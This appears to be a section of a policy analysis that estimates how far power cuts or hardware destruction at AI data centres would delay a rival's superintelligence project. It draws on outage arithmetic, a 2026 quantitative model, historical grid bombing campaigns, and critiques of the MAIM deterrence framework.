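**On-site generation.** Turbines that can supply 500 megawatts halve a 1,000-megawatt campus's loss from a blackout, provided its buildings are intact. If the grid still delivers a quarter of the normal supply, the campus has 750 megawatts and lacks only a quarter of its power. It would lose less than a quarter of its computing if it slowed its chips, because in the ideal case a chip on three-quarters of its power runs at 91 percent of its full speed. That would cut the loss over 120 days from 30 campus-days to 11, although the real saving would be smaller.

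A data centre campus with priority supply would lose no power to rationing as long as the lines to it worked. It would still black out in a general grid collapse like Ukraine's in November 2022.

**Power too unstable to use.** The formula counts only the hours without power, so it misses the time needed to restart. If each restart takes three hours, a single eight-hour cut costs eleven hours of work, and 120 such days cost 55 campus-days. The same eight hours in shorter pieces do more harm:

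| Eight hours without power each day, for 120 days | Hours of work lost per day | Campus-days lost | Project-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut of eight hours | 11 | 55 | 13.75 |
| Four cuts of two hours | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| Eight cuts of one hour | 24 | 120 | 30 |

In the last row, the power returns for two hours at a time, and the campus never finishes restarting. It loses as much work as in a complete blackout, even though the grid's statistics would show supply for two-thirds of the day. A battery that could power the campus for an hour would prevent nearly all of this loss, provided the grid could recharge it between cuts. A developer without such a battery might do better to run a small part of the campus continuously on its own generators.

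The three-hour restart is the least certain figure here. If it took one hour, eight one-hour cuts would cost 80 campus-days instead of 120.

### A published estimate for destroyed hardware

A power outage leaves the chips intact. A quantitative model published in 2026 covers the more severe case in which an attacker destroys them. It estimates how long attacks on data centres, chip factories, or both would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence.

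The model starts from a target for effective computing, which is a country's physical computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A forecast of world chip production gives the total stock for each year, and a database of large AI sites helps divide it between countries. China's share is set at 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that tighter controls will reduce it from about 14 percent now. More computing also speeds up the search for better algorithms, since researchers and AI systems use it for experiments. The model then removes part of the stock and calculates the resulting delay in reaching the target.

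Destroying half to nine-tenths of a country's existing chips has little effect because the stock is growing so fast. If the stock triples every year, a country that starts with 1 unit of computing and loses nine-tenths of it keeps 0.1 and adds 2 more within a year. It then has 2.1 units instead of 3.

At best, attacks on chip production delay the target by nearly ten times as much, because most of the computing that will matter does not exist yet. They work best early, because by the time a government had strong evidence that superintelligence was near, its rival would already have installed most of the chips it needed. In the harshest case, the rival loses 90 percent of its computing at the start, and 90 percent of its new computing is destroyed every month, indefinitely.

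In every case modelled, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most about three years. The model's author suggests a rough range of one to five years for delays in general.

The defending government can win back much of that time by pooling the surviving chips. In the model, the leading developer gets nine-tenths of them, and of all later production, and uses them only for research. That nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and chip production. Suppose the leading developer starts with a fifth of the country's computing and an attack destroys three-quarters of the total. Nine-tenths of the remaining quarter is 22.5 percent of the original stock, slightly more than the developer had before. In the model, pooling after a weaker attack on chip factories alone could also leave the leader better off than if nothing had happened.

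The estimated delay assumes that the defender keeps racing and pays for every planned data centre. The author admits that attacks would probably frighten private investors, and the delay would be longer if governments did not replace the lost money. The estimate also relies on a forecast in which AI greatly accelerates its own development. If algorithms improved more slowly, a country would depend more on its chips and would take longer to recover from losing them. The model counts only lost computing, so any delay from dead engineers, a wider war or a collapsing economy would be extra.

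Cutting power to a given amount of computing hardware should generally delay an AI project less than destroying that hardware. The campus can use all its chips again as soon as power returns, and a government can pool computing from the sites that still have electricity. The exception would be a national blackout that stopped almost every data centre for years. In the campaigns with usable figures, most users had some power again within about four months.

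### What happens to the neighbours

A national electricity shortage would reach a protected campus last. Suppose a country's peak demand is 20 gigawatts, of which the campus takes 1 and other protected users, such as hospitals and waterworks, take 3. Operators could cut off the remaining 16 gigawatts, including almost every home, before cutting power to the campus or the other protected users. An attacker would have to remove more than four-fifths of the supply to force the government to choose between the campus and the hospitals.

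Keeping the campus running through a smaller shortage also leaves less power for its neighbours. If an average home draws half a kilowatt, a gigawatt campus uses as much as two million homes. Protecting it from eight hours of cuts a day for 120 days would take 960 gigawatt-hours from everyone else. People would know where the power was going and resent it. A government might accept that resentment for the sake of an AI lead, but Ukraine put households before steelworks.

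Damage to the network near a campus would affect fewer people than a national shortage, but it would seldom affect only the campus. The accidental fire at the North Hyde substation cut off more than 70,000 customers besides Heathrow. A campus that suddenly stops drawing a gigawatt can also disturb the surrounding grid, as the Virginia data centres did when they switched to backup power.

Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM could ask developers to build data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. The most isolated design would be a remote campus with its own power station. But an attacker could cut power to that campus only by striking the station, which is hard to present as a milder step than striking the data centre.

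Other proposals would make power harder to cut. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, sees the building boom as a chance to modernise the American grid with technologies that would protect both the grid and AI development from attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its whole AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the country can get through the transition without a disaster, whoever leads. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening AI sites and having both countries publicly promise not to attack each other's projects.

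Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because their system depends on mutual vulnerability. That request conflicts with ordinary precautions. A developer's turbines make its campus harder to shut down, and a rival cannot easily tell whether the developer bought them for that reason.

### Keeping the power off

In the worked example, an attacker would have to keep the campus without power for four days to delay the project by one day. To delay it for longer, the attacker would have to strike again after repairs, as American aircraft did in North Vietnam and Russia has done in Ukraine. If the target were a nuclear power, the attacker would have to decide each time whether to attack its territory again.

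Hendrycks and Khoja expect a gradual approach to lower the risk. Early, limited sabotage would tell the rival that it had crossed a line and give it time to negotiate. If the rival instead hardened its sites and refused to talk, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. The rival would also have spent money and effort on protection that it could have put into research.

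A short power cut looks like a good candidate for an early warning because it destroys little and delays the project very little, but this also limits its value as a threat. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers a successful attack, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that MAIM can still steer a determined rival towards safer methods. With power cuts, the incentive to continue is stronger than the objection supposes, because a developer that expects to lose ten days of work over four months would rather lose them than stop.

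In Serbia, NATO moved from graphite munitions to destroying transformers within three weeks. A state trying to delay an AI project would face the same pressure to use more force each time power was restored. Milosevic could not retaliate against power stations in NATO countries, but the United States and China could each attack the other's grid, and Iran's threat to black out its Gulf neighbours shows that even a much weaker state may respond this way.

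The 2026 model's author expects the victim of an attack to move its work into hardened sites under military control and to concentrate on AI that could defeat the new threat. The attacker would then find it harder to see what the project was doing or to judge when to strike again. The two countries would also be at war or close to it, so the attacker would have less chance of using the delay as intended, for example to negotiate limits or learn to make AI safe.

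In the model, repeated attacks are more effective than a single one because they keep new computing from replacing the old. They are also the biggest obstacle to peace talks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can add inspections. But an inspection agreement requires cooperation from a government whose territory the other side may have been attacking for months.

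### AI training as war production

Griffith thought attacking electricity made sense only to slow arms production in a long war against a country that made its own weapons and had little outside help. Like an arms factory, AI training uses a lot of power, and a large share of the training takes place at a few sites.

It would also stop faster. Griffith records that in 1943 American analysts rejected Japan's power system as a target partly because they thought large attacks would need six months to a year to weaken the country. Factories had stocks to use up first, but a training run has none and stops within minutes of losing its last source of power.

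The comparison weakens after that. An army uses up shells, so shells that a factory fails to make in June are missing in July. A developer needs to train a model only once and can then copy it freely. Days without power delay the model, which matters only if the rival can use the time. If the two countries are a year apart, ten days will change very little.

Griffith's condition about outside help is also hard to meet. North Korea and North Vietnam had to import weapons by rail and sea to make up for lost production, but an AI developer can send its work abroad over a cable if an ally has spare chips and the two governments trust each other with the model. Renting enough chips for the largest training runs would be difficult, but smaller experiments could move within hours.

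The resemblance is closest during the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as a red line. If AI systems did the research themselves, a campus without electricity would lose its researchers as well as its machines. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining a decade's worth of research in a year. At that pace, ten lost project-days would delay a hundred days' worth of ordinary progress.

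The rival would still gain only ten calendar days. Whether that was enough would depend on how close the rival was and how long the recursion lasted. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to last months to years, which would leave time for repeated attacks and also for repairs. They disagree with another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days or weeks. If Abecassis is right, a well-timed blackout could delay much of the recursion, but the attacker would have to know almost immediately that it had begun.
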